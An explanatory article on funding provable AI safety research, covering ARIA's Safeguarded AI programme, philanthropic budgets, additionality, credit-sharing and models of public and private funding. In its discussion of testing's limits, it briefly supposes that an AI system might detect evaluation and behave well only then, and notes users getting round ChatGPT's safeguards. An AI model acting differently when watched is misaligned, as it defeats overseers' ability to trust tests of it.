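# Additionality and crowding out between public and philanthropic funding of provable AI safety

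## Provable safety research and who pays for it

Provable safety research is a branch of AI safety that seeks mathematically checkable guarantees about what an AI system, or software it produces, will do. Most AI safety work relies on testing, in which people try a system on many inputs, look for failures and fix the ones they find. Provable safety researchers want a proof that, under stated assumptions, certain failures cannot happen, or that their probability stays below a given number. Governments, philanthropic foundations and companies all fund this work, and what one spends can change how much good the others' money does.

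The best-known public backer of provable AI safety is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body. Suppose a donor has £10m for the same field. The programme may pay for the projects she had in mind, in which case her money would add little. It may also train researchers and build tools that let her £10m achieve more.

### A model, a specification and a proof

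In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave this family of approaches a common name and three-part structure. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world around it. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, which a society would ideally settle by deliberation. The *verifier* produces the guarantee, which in the strongest case is a proof, checkable by anyone, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

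One of their examples is a self-driving car. The world model describes the scenarios in which the car will operate, including other vehicles, weather, sensors and people. The specification is a rulebook that ranks its rules by priority. The verifier has to establish that the driving system obeys the rulebook in the scenarios the model covers. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over under a smaller set of core rules.

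The world model, the least familiar of the three parts, is included because harm happens outside the AI system. Whether a chatbot's advice hurts someone depends on who reads it and what they do next. Without a world model, a verifier can only prove statements about which outputs follow which inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee they provide, and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 1 is ad hoc testing, and level 4 is an automated search for inputs that make the system fail. At level 9 the verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to check.

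Even if a safety proof is flawless, its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model it uses. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

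The argument for taking on this burden starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also detect when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge-building, noting that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that better structural theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

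A sceptic can answer that an economy or a city full of people is far more complex than a bridge, and that no one can model such things accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This falls short of what a donor would want, because an accurate model inside a neural network may be one that nobody can read. They concede that models of human behaviour may not be both accurate and readable. They propose modelling people loosely, as a set of possible behaviours, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. The resulting proof is sounder but probably much harder to find. Their nearer targets are correspondingly narrow, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or computers that nobody can log into without the right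 credentials.

The field's oldest tool is formal verification, which means proving by machine-checked mathematics that a system meets a written specification. For a program that sorts lists, the specification requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. A proof shows that the program does this for every possible list, not just the ones tested. An engineer or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a separate program called a proof checker rejects it if any step does not follow. Finding a proof can take a great deal of expert labour, but the checker may be only a few hundred lines of code. People have to trust the checker and the specification, but not whoever found the proof, so researchers hope to use AI systems they would not trust with much else to search for proofs.

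The demonstration of formal verification that people in the field cite most readily is HACMS, a programme of DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of the British programme, that formally verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of those components was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). David Dalrymple told The Next Web (2024) that proofs rule out vulnerabilities only under assumptions about what an attacker can do to the physical machine, and attackers have broken some verified systems through the underlying hardware. Proof is also expensive because the effort it takes has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. Expert labour is the main expense in formal verification, so cheaper AI labour could change how much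 verification a pound buys.

### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

The British government set up ARIA in 2023 to fund high-risk, high-reward research, and its strategy soon drew comparisons with DARPA. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and will run until the end of 2027. Dalrymple designed the programme and led it at first. Nora Ammann, one of his co-authors on guaranteed safe AI, now directs it.

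The tooling strand of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme pays for open-source software and the mathematics behind it. The plan includes a common formal language for describing very different kinds of system, a store where many AI agents can write and check proofs in parallel, and interfaces for people to review the specifications. A smaller line of social science work examines who decides which risks are acceptable. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA's first call for theory offered up to £3.5m for the first year, and ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards. That is roughly £220,000 to £350,000 each. The recipients in ARIA's *Funded projects* are mostly university groups, including ones at Oxford, Edinburgh, York, Pisa and Tallinn, with a few independent researchers. By May 2026, Ammann wrote, the tooling strand was fully funded.

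The applications strand pays teams to use such methods on real systems, and ARIA now focuses it on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22m, an average of £2.75m each. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. Through its *Safeguarded AI* call for further cybersecurity teams, ARIA accepts applications at any time and reviews them every quarter. Each team works in eight-week sprints to build a security-critical piece of software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, and a central testing partner attacks the results. ARIA expects to fund only a few teams this way and may make no awards in a given quarter.

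The programme's aim has changed since 2024. ARIA first wanted to show that a powerful AI system could be deployed behind a mathematical "gatekeeper" that checks what it does. It has since cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved that strand's £18m into tooling, and most of the present work uses AI to prove properties of software and hardware. Both aims fall under provable safety, but a donor who cares mainly about guarantees on the behaviour of AI systems themselves should not count the whole £59m as already spent on that purpose.

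### Public, philanthropic and commercial money

The other large British sum goes to the AI Security Institute. This government body tests the most powerful AI models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120m, twice the whole budget of Safeguarded AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists testing, research and technical standards as the purposes, but gives no period for the money and earmarks none of it for verification. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the Budget confirmed the sum a few days later. Some of the money may reach provable safety, perhaps through the Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund with outside co-funders, but the amount is unknown.

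CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts the same package at around £600m. Biosecurity received the largest share, and £130m went to new cyber-defence projects. Those projects could in principle buy verified software, but the Treasury's plans for them mention AI tools that find vulnerabilities and agents that defend networks, a different approach to the same problem. In the United States, HACMS remains the obvious precedent for public funding of formal verification, although DARPA aimed it at conventional software.

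Philanthropic funding is larger and harder to break down. Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, is the biggest private funder of AI safety, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving expects the 2026 figure to be over $1bn, with $352m of it committed in August alone.

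Those totals are not broken down by approach. Two of the recent grants are close to provable safety. Coefficient Giving approved $160m for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will scale up what the funder calls rigorous alignment research, and an initial $10m for an institute through which Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Either organisation might end up proving theorems about AI systems. However, Coefficient Giving's short descriptions of the grants mention neither formal verification nor guarantees, and the word "rigorous" is not enough to count them as provable safety funding.

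Four other philanthropic funders matter for the comparison, and their figures are rougher:

- Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60m to AI safety in 2025 by its own staff's account. The running total on its website then rose from $89m at the end of that year to $266m in June 2026.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, announced plans to give $20m to $40m in 2026.
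- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced a $10m programme for foundational research in AI safety.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1bn in 2026 across all its causes, which also include life sciences and the economic effects of AI.

Some dollars appear twice in such lists, because funders also give through one another.

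| Funder | Amount | Period | Part identifiable as provable safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI (public) | £59m (about $79m) | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | All, on a broad definition | ARIA; Ammann |
| UK AI Security Institute, new money (public) | £120m (about $161m) | Not stated | Unknown; no earmark | HM Treasury |
| Coefficient Giving | $168m | 2024 | Unknown | Coefficient Giving |
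| Coefficient Giving | $351m | 2025 | Unknown | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn, expected | 2026 | Unknown | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60m | 2025 | Unknown | Longview staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20m to $40m, planned | 2026 | Unknown | The fund's announcement |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | Programme announced in 2025 | Unknown | The foundation's announcement |
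| OpenAI Foundation | $1bn, planned, all causes | 2026 | Unknown | The foundation's announcement |

The dollar equivalents use the exchange rate CNA gave in October 2026, £0.7472 to the dollar. The fourth column is "unknown" in all but one row, which is the main difficulty in comparing public with philanthropic money for provable safety. The totals for general AI safety are fairly good, but there are almost none for provable safety outside ARIA.

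Commercial funding is even harder to measure, and no total is available. Makers of aircraft controllers have used formal models for years. AI companies have a newer reason to invest in formal methods, because a proof checker can mark a model's mathematical answers automatically and reliably. Ammann's reading list includes DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write formal proofs, and a November 2025 *Nature* paper in which Google DeepMind researchers reached Olympiad level in formal mathematical reasoning. The companies wanted better reasoning systems, but their provers may also make verification cheaper for everyone without donors paying for it. Ammann also expects some of ARIA's application projects to become commercial and attract further investment.

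### How large is £59m?

Spread evenly over three and a half years, £59m is about £17m ($23m) a year, a little over 2% of the $1bn or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed about four and a half times the value of the whole British programme, and its grant to Resolution was twice the size of the programme. By the standards of 2026, £59m is not a large government commitment to AI safety.

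The phrase was more reasonable when ARIA launched the programme. In 2024 the same $23m a year came to 13% of Coefficient Giving's commitments. Even this figure may be too low, because it counts only one year of ARIA's programme, while Coefficient Giving appears to count the full value of a grant when it makes it. Its $68m renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers three years, and its grant of more than $70m to the safety laboratory Redwood Research covers two. If ARIA's programme is also counted as a single commitment, its $79m equals nearly half of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2024. The programme's budget has stayed at £59m since then, while Coefficient Giving's total has grown about sixfold.

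Although Coefficient Giving spends more on AI safety as a whole, ARIA could be the larger funder of provable safety. Coefficient Giving would outspend ARIA there in a year only if it put more than about 2.3% of its 2026 money into the field, and no published figure settles whether it does. In a 2024 notice carried by Innovate UK Business Connect, ARIA said that very little R&D effort had gone into quantitative safety guarantees, and Dalrymple and colleagues called their strategy underexplored the same year. Both statements come from overlapping groups with an interest in recruiting others to the field, so they amount to one piece of evidence, though they are still plausible. A programme that is small relative to AI safety as a whole can still provide most of the money for provable safety, which is the field the donor with £10m is giving to.

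### Average and marginal value

Totals of this kind can mislead donors about the value of giving more. The average value of a field's funding is all the good it does divided by the pounds spent, while the marginal value is the good the next pound does. A donor deciding whether to give the next pound needs the marginal value, but funders usually publish totals and success stories, which are evidence about the average.

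The average return on funding can be much higher than the return on an additional gift. As an invented example, suppose ARIA's £59m produces 590 units of whatever the donor values, or ten per million pounds. If ARIA chose its projects well, it funded the best ones first, so the donor's £10m goes to the remaining projects and produces, say, 30 units, or three per million. The average over the combined £69m is still almost nine per million, so she would overrate her gift threefold if she judged it by that average.

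The marginal pound can also achieve more than the average one. The first pounds spent on a new proof language pay for definitions and prototypes that hardly anyone can use, and the benefit comes later, when somebody verifies a system that people depend on. Ammann expects others to build the most consequential applications of ARIA's toolkit after the programme has ended. If she is right, a team that starts with a finished, free toolkit in 2028 will get more verified software per pound than a team that had to build its own in 2024, and a donor who waits for the toolkit will achieve more than one who gave during its development.

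ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects cost £2.75m each on average. The donor cannot judge from this average whether a ninth project would be worth more or less than the first eight, because she would need to know what it is and whether ARIA or someone else would have funded it anyway.

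## Additionality: what a grant changes

The *additionality* of a grant is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the outcome with the grant and Y₀ is the outcome that would have occurred without it. The donor with £10m can eventually observe Y₁ by looking at what her team produced, but Y₀ is unobservable, so she has to estimate it. Most disputes about additionality are about that estimate.

The situation before the grant is often a bad substitute for Y₀. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for English housing and regeneration projects, gives an example in which employment in an area rises from 8,000 to 20,000 jobs over ten years. If employment would have reached 15,000 anyway, the project added 5,000 jobs, not 12,000. If it would have fallen to 5,000, the project added 15,000. AI systems are getting better at writing proofs whether or not any donor gives money, so a before-and-after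 comparison would include progress that a provable safety grant did not cause.

### More, sooner or different

The answer also depends on which outcome the donor counts. Her £10m raises spending on provable safety by £10m only if no other funder spends less because of her gift. Even then, the extra spending may not produce more research. If the few people who can do the work already have jobs in the field, the money may mostly raise their pay.

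A grant can also bring the same research forward, for example when a team that would have won public money in 2027 starts in 2026 instead. The Homes and Communities Agency counts earlier activity as additional, and suggests discounting later benefits where the gap is large. In AI safety, a year could matter much more than ordinary discounting implies, because a proof technique may be of little use if it arrives after companies have deployed the system it was meant for.

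Finally, a grant can change what people work on. A university mathematician with a permanent post will do research even without the donor's help. ARIA's theory grants went mostly to university groups, so much of their effect was probably to move researchers to a new subject. The additional value of such a grant is the value of the new work minus the value of the work it replaced. The donor may find this difference hard to judge if the old work was good mathematics.

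### The government's terms

British officials have to estimate Y₀ whenever they propose significant public spending. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising such proposals, calls it "business as usual" and warns that this does not mean doing nothing. Officials must consider how people and organisations would pursue their own aims without the new policy, and what public bodies would do with the budgets they already have. The manual defines additionality as the outcomes that result from the intervention, and gives names to the main reasons why a project's headline figure overstates them:

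- *Deadweight* is the part of the outcome that would have happened without any intervention, such as a verified program that the team would have written anyway.
- *Leakage* is the part that goes to people or places outside the target. If the donor wants guarantees about AI systems and only aircraft makers use the resulting tools, the benefit is real but has leaked.
- *Displacement* is an improvement in one place that a loss nearby offsets, as when a new laboratory hires its staff from another safety laboratory.
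- *Substitution* happens when an organisation swaps one activity or type of worker for a similar one in order to qualify for support, without producing more. A company might give its existing testers a new title that fits the grant.

The Homes and Communities Agency put these terms into one formula. G is the gross outcome, L, D and S are the proportions lost to leakage, displacement and substitution, and M is a multiplier for knock-on effects such as local spending. The same letters with a zero describe the case without the intervention, so the whole second half is deadweight:

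N = G(1 − L)(1 − D)(1 − S)M − G₀(1 − L₀)(1 − D₀)(1 − S₀)M₀

One of its worked examples is a business support project expected to create 500 jobs, in firms that would have created 80 without help. A tenth of the 500 go to people from outside the neighbourhood, which leaves 450. Half of those come at the expense of competing local firms, which leaves 225. A multiplier of 1.15 raises the figure to 259. The same adjustments reduce the 80 jobs to 41. The net effect is 259 − 41 = 218 jobs, or 44% of the 500 expected. The example leaves out substitution, which would lower the figure further.

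The government has withdrawn the Homes and Communities Agency's guide as no longer current, so its standard percentages are unreliable today. The formula is only accounting and still works, but deciding how wide an area to count is harder. In another of the agency's examples, a waterfront scheme delivers 50 homes where a private developer would have built 20. It adds 30 homes on the site but only 21 across the wider area, because nearby builders cut back. At the national level, the UK government is stricter and tells officials to assume by default that every job a project creates draws a worker from another job.

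People who can write formal proofs are scarce, so a donor who funds provable safety may draw them from other AI safety teams. If she hires ten people this way, she adds ten to provable safety but none to AI safety as a whole. Whether that counts as success depends on whether she wanted to support provable safety in particular or AI safety in general.

### What rejected applicants do

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, estimated Y₀ for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of science. They used all applications from 1980 to 2000 for the R01, the NIH's standard research grant, including the unsuccessful ones. Simply comparing winners with losers would mislead, because reviewers try to pick the better scientists, who would publish more even without a grant.

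Jacob and Lefgren used the funding cut-off to get around this problem. The NIH generally funds applications in order of their reviewers' scores, best first, until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are likely to be about equally good, so a gap in their later publications is probably due to the grant. Because the NIH sometimes departs from the order of the scores, Jacob and Lefgren used an applicant's side of the cut-off to predict who received money, and estimated the effect of the grant from that prediction.

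A grant worth about $1.7m led to one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. An ordinary regression gave a similar estimate. A 7% increase implies that a typical applicant would have published about 14 papers without the grant and 15 with it. Crediting the grant with all 15 would give a cost of about $110,000 a paper, but each additional paper cost about $1.7m.

Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that research funding is a competitive market, in which scientists who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere. If so, Y₀ is almost the same research, paid for by a different funder. That would be discouraging for a donor, but Jacob and Lefgren measured the effect on the applicant, not on science as a whole. A foundation that funds a rejected applicant has less money for someone else, whose lost research the comparison leaves out. A grant can therefore add a good deal to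 total research while adding little to its winner's output. The cut-off method is also informative mainly about applicants near the line, and counting an applicant's own papers misses those that project staff publish without her.

There is also evidence that replacement money does not always arrive in time. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked university payment records to earnings and tax data for people working in NIH-funded laboratories. They compared career changes in laboratories whose funding lapsed for more than 30 days with those in other laboratories. In laboratories with a single R01, an interruption raised the probability that a worker was no longer employed in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. Both findings can be true, because a senior scientist may get through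 a funding gap in which a junior colleague loses her job.

When ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, a provable safety team that it rejected had few other funders to turn to, and probably resembled a laboratory with one grant. Philanthropic budgets for AI safety have since grown several times over, so a good team that ARIA rejects in 2026 has a better chance of finding another funder, and the additionality of a grant to such a team has probably fallen. The donor can check this more easily than Jacob and Lefgren could, by asking applicants what they will do if she says no and asking other funders whether they have seen the same proposal. Applicants have a reason to say that they will stop, so she should give more weight to the other funders' answers.

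### Why ARIA stopped its machine-learning strand

ARIA applies its own additionality test. Ammann lists three things an ARIA programme should do, one of which is to seek a capability that "is unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". In the notation above, ARIA looks for projects with a low Y₀. It also has to keep checking Y₀, because it can rise after a programme has started.

In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18m award to run the machine-learning work of Safeguarded AI from early 2026 to the end of 2027. The winner was to adapt the most advanced AI systems to the programme's methods, so that they could produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped the competition and would put the money into its open-source toolkit. Dalrymple gave his reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*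 (2025). His argument has roughly these premises:

1. The programme needs AI systems that can write formal models, specifications and proofs.
2. The leading AI companies will soon produce many of these capabilities by default, without ARIA's money.
3. A dedicated £18m team would therefore add much less than ARIA had expected when it designed the programme.
4. The same money would add more if ARIA spent it on the toolkit.

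Dalrymple supported the claim that companies would deliver by citing the previous year, when four or five leading models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He also cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, but these covered software tasks, so he was extrapolating from writing code to writing formal proofs. That is reasonable, because proofs can be checked automatically, which gives companies a reason to train their models on them. Six months later the record was mixed. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that AI agents could produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and that people's ability to verify software had not kept pace.

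Even if the companies build the capability, they may not build it in a form that supports guarantees. For ordinary software this matters less than one might expect, because ARIA can rent a company's model and check the proofs it produces without trusting the model or the company. This is the best point in Dalrymple's favour, and it covers most of what the programme now does.

The inference is weaker for work that can't be checked automatically. A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification but not that the specification captures what people wanted, so companies have no equally easy signal for training models to write good specifications. Ammann expects the need for trust to concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them. The toolkit includes ways for people to write and audit specifications, so ARIA is spending some of its money on the part that companies are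 least likely to supply.

Guarantees about AI systems themselves are a harder case. Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid, where a direct proof of stability may be infeasible. One alternative is to train a certificate, a second mathematical object whose existence implies that the grid stays stable and which is far easier to check than to find. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant has no obvious reason to train grid controllers that come with certificates, so a donor who cares about this kind of guarantee should not assume that it will be developed by default.

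The £18m would also have created an institution. ARIA wanted a new British nonprofit with strong cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about its technology served humanity. It barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Five months later it was relying on for-profit companies for the capability. That is consistent with its earlier position if someone checks everything the companies' models produce, but better models do not replace the institution. The nonprofit was also due to take over maintaining the toolkit's code in 2027, and Ammann now lists the toolkit's upkeep after the programme among her open questions.

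Dalrymple's own forecast weakens the case for moving the money to tooling. If AI agents can soon do months of programming in an hour, they may be able to write a verification toolkit too, which would raise the toolkit's Y₀. Ammann partly answers this in her thesis, arguing that engineers designed today's proof tools for human users and that the field needs a common foundation, like the one the relational model gave databases. Faster programming does not by itself produce a shared standard, and a company that builds a private toolkit may have little reason to give it to its rivals. This argument is plausible, but ARIA has published no estimate of how likely a free, open toolkit would be without its funding.

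Stopping the competition may also have given up little. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that he would have selected no team. If he was right, continuing would have offered a less than even chance of a working £18m organisation.

ARIA gave a different kind of reason when it dropped a second set of grants in 2026. The planned grants were for applications in physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains. They were meant to demonstrate a restricted way of deploying powerful AI, safer than offering it to everyone through a general-purpose chat service. ARIA now thinks the speed of progress has disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. It argued that the demonstration would do less good even if it succeeded, not that somebody else would fund the applications. Y₁ had therefore fallen, while Y₀ might be as low as ever.

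A donor has to treat the two decisions differently. If she believes companies will build provers, she should not fund that work, however much she values it. If she disagrees with ARIA about the value of restricted deployment, her money might be highly additional if spent on the work the cancelled round would have funded. The first-round projects are running to their planned end, and ARIA is considering extensions for only a few. Researchers on one of them interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. The project's next stage could be a good test, provided its industrial partners would not pay for it themselves.

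### Two funders, one result

Each grant discussed so far had one funder. ARIA's cancelled award would have had at least two, because bidders had to show that other funders had promised at least £3.6m on condition that ARIA paid its £18m. If an outside funder had made that promise and the resulting organisation had produced 100 units of value, the organisation would not have existed without both funders. By the simple counterfactual test, each could therefore claim all 100 units, for a total of 200. A reader who added up their annual reports would think the field had achieved twice what it had.

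The *Shapley value*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result into shares that add up to the total. Each funder's share is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the funders could have joined. If ARIA joins first, it adds nothing and the outside funder then adds 100. If the outside funder joins first, ARIA adds the 100. Each funder's share is therefore 50. The method also gives a sensible answer in the opposite case, where either funder alone would have paid for everything.

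| Case | ARIA alone | Outside funder alone | Both | Simple counterfactual, each | Total claimed | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Either is enough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The two funders get equal shares, even though one pays five times as much as the other, because the method assigns credit for being necessary, and here £3.6m was as necessary as £18m. If each £3.6m counts as a separate contributor, and all six are necessary, ARIA's five slices earn five sixths of the credit, the same as its share of the money. Funders who use Shapley values to divide credit must therefore first agree on what counts as a contributor.

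To decide whether to join, the outside funder needs to know what ARIA would do with its £18m if she declined. The strand's history suggests ARIA would spend it on tooling, since that is where it moved the money. Suppose the toolkit would have turned the £18m into 70 units, and the outside funder's £3.6m could produce 40 units elsewhere. The world gets 100 units if she joins and 70 + 40 = 110 if she declines. Her contribution to the joint organisation is therefore 100 − 70 = 30 units, less than the 40 she gives up. Crediting her with all 100 units, or with a share of 50, would have led her to join. The simple test was wrong because it left out what ARIA's money would achieve without her, a mistake the UK government warns officials against when it defines business as usual.

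The same manual advises against dividing up the benefits of projects that work only together. A new railway line needs stations, track and signals, so officials should assess the line as a whole rather than work out the signals' share of its value. They can then choose the best way to provide each part. Two funders considering a joint grant can likewise compare funding the whole organisation with the best separate uses of their money, and leave the question of credit until afterwards.

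Shapley values mislead a donor most when another funder has already committed. If ARIA has signed a contract that covers the full cost of a project, her £10m adds nothing to it, although the table would give her half the credit. Her contribution is zero only because ARIA has signed. If neither funder has committed and each expects the other to pay, both will conclude that their own gift adds nothing, and the project will get no money.

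## Room for more funding when public money arrives

A signed contract from ARIA for the whole cost of a project is an extreme case. More often, ARIA pays for some projects and the donor pays for others, and ARIA's spending changes what the donor's next pound can buy. GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities for donors, calls this the question of *room for more funding*. In GiveWell's early writing, the phrase meant the result of an additional donation, as distinct from the charity's official use of the money. A charity can accept a gift earmarked for one programme and move its unrestricted money elsewhere, so the donor may learn little from the official use.

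GiveWell (2021) later defined room for more funding as the total value of the opportunities it has found that meet a given *funding bar*, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder still makes a grant. GiveWell states its bar in multiples of the good done by giving cash to poor households. In its example, researchers find $5m of malaria medication to fund in Chad and $5m in Burkina Faso, both eight times as cost-effective as cash, and $20m of cash transfers in Nigeria. If the bar is eight times cash, there is $10m of room for more funding, although the three programmes could spend $30m.

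Room for more funding therefore depends on the funder as well as on the charities. In 2026 GiveWell lowered its bar from eight times its benchmark to six, and it estimated in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that this might allow about $90m of extra grants that year, although the programmes themselves were no better than before. Room also depends on how hard people have looked for it. GiveWell expected its total to rise from about $200m in 2020 to $450m in 2021, and said the growth of its research team was the biggest reason for the rapid increase in recent years.

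### Room in a use, not in a cause

GiveWell's examples show why a donor should ask about a particular use of money. GiveWell argued that Smile Train, a surgery charity, was short of skilled surgeons for its core programme, so more money would not buy more operations. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, it concluded that the relief effort had no room for more funding, because the Japanese government could afford the best response and asked nonprofits for only limited help. In Haiti in 2010 the need was dire, but many obstacles were logistical, and GiveWell could not tell whether more money would help.

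None of these judgements covered a whole cause. A surgery charity with too few surgeons might still have a good use for money spent on training them. Whether "provable safety" has room for more funding is also too broad a question, because ARIA funds particular kinds of work and not others. Asking the teams if they need more money is not enough either, because GiveWell almost never meets a charity that says it has enough. GiveWell instead asks how a charity's activities would change at several levels of total funding, and later checks whether they did. The donor could ask a verification team the same question for total funding of £1m, £3m and £10m.

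### When public money buys the same thing

Suppose ARIA and private donors pay for the same kind of work, such as small grants to theorists, and the best projects get money first. Public and philanthropic pounds are then *substitutes*, which means that more of one lowers the value of more of the other. A simple model lets the value V of the work grow with the logarithm of total annual spending S, in millions of pounds:

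V = ln S

If value is the natural logarithm of total spending, S, every doubling of spending adds the same value, so going from £10m to £20m adds as much as going from £5m to £10m. The marginal value of the next pound is 1/S.

If philanthropists alone spend £10m a year, their next pound is worth 1/10. If ARIA adds £17m a year, roughly the average for its programme, the total is £27m and the next pound is worth 1/27, about 37% of its former value.

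In this model, each pound of public money also reduces the room for more funding by a pound. If the philanthropists' bar is 1/30, they stop when total spending reaches £30m. Without ARIA they have room for another £20m, and with ARIA only £3m. If they lower the bar by a quarter, as GiveWell did with its own, they stop at £40m and have £13m of room left with ARIA. The recent growth of philanthropic budgets for AI safety should lower bars, but Coefficient Giving still expects to reject many proposals, including good ones.

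The 37% figure applies to the next pound, but the donor is giving £10m. If other philanthropists already give £10m, her gift doubles the total without public money, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69. With ARIA's money, it raises the total from £27m to £37m, a gain of 0.32. Her whole gift therefore keeps about 45% of the value it would have without ARIA, slightly more than the next pound does.

### When public money buys something else

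ARIA's tools and a donor's projects may instead be *complements*, which means that more of one raises the value of more of the other. A verification team can do little without tools, and nobody benefits from tools that no team uses. Let T be annual spending on tooling and A annual spending on applications, both in millions of pounds:

V = √(T × A)

If A is spending on applications and T is spending on tooling, the next pound for applications is worth ½√(T/A), and the next pound for tooling is worth ½√(A/T). Suppose philanthropists spend £10m a year on applications, and public money raises spending on tooling from £4m to £17m.

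| Value of the next pound | Tooling at £4m | Tooling at £17m | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given to applications | 0.32 | 0.65 | About 2.1 times as much |
| Given to tooling | 0.79 | 0.38 | About half as much |

The public money has doubled the value of a gift to applications and halved the value of a gift to tooling. Before it arrived, a pound did 2.5 times as much good in tooling as in applications, but it now does 1.7 times as much good in applications. If the donor had chosen tooling in 2023 and never reviewed that choice, she would now be giving where her money does less good.

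These figures depend on guesses, such as the equal weight that the square root gives tooling and applications. If tooling had an exponent of 0.2 and applications 0.8, the same public money would raise the value of a pound spent on applications by about a third instead of doubling it.

The starting figure of £4m matters even more, because it leaves out the proof tools that engineers have built over decades and that teams can already use. If those tools are worth £100m of spending, ARIA's money raises the total from £104m to £117m, and the value of a pound spent on applications rises by only 6%. Ammann is in effect betting that the existing tools will count for little once many AI agents work in parallel on proofs that may be orders of magnitude larger than any so far. How much ARIA's money raises the value of application funding depends on whether she is right.

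### Telling the two cases apart

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of the hours teams need to verify similar software with ARIA's toolkit and with older tools. ARIA's cybersecurity teams work in eight-week sprints, so they could produce these figures quickly. If the toolkit greatly reduces the hours needed, it complements application grants. Use by teams without ARIA money would be stronger evidence, since ARIA's own grantees have other reasons to adopt it.

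Ammann's thesis does not settle how closely the toolkit and application strands depend on each other. She writes that the toolkit makes the programme's demonstrations possible, but also that application teams use "current capability" on real problems. A team that relies on current tools gains nothing from the new ones. Until the toolkit works, the two strands need many of the same engineers, so they may be substitutes in 2026 and complements in 2028.

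Overlap between applicants would suggest that ARIA's funding is a substitute for the donor's. If the teams that approach her have also applied to ARIA with the same proposal, the public money serves the purpose she had in mind for her own. If they bring her ideas that only make sense once ARIA's tools exist, the public money complements hers.

### Fields that are too small

Both models assume that extra spending on one thing does less and less good if everything else is held fixed. In a very small field, each pound may instead make the next one more useful, because a lone theorist has nobody to check her ideas and a team of three cannot spare anyone to build shared software. If value grows with the square of total spending S in this range, the value of the next pound is 2S. ARIA's £17m raises S from £10m to £27m, so the value of the next pound rises from 20 to 54, or 2.7 times, whereas in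 the logarithmic case it falls by the same factor.

Such growth cannot go on for ever. A more realistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so public money could raise the value of a philanthropic pound while the field is small and lower it later. The donor needs to know roughly where the field is on the curve.

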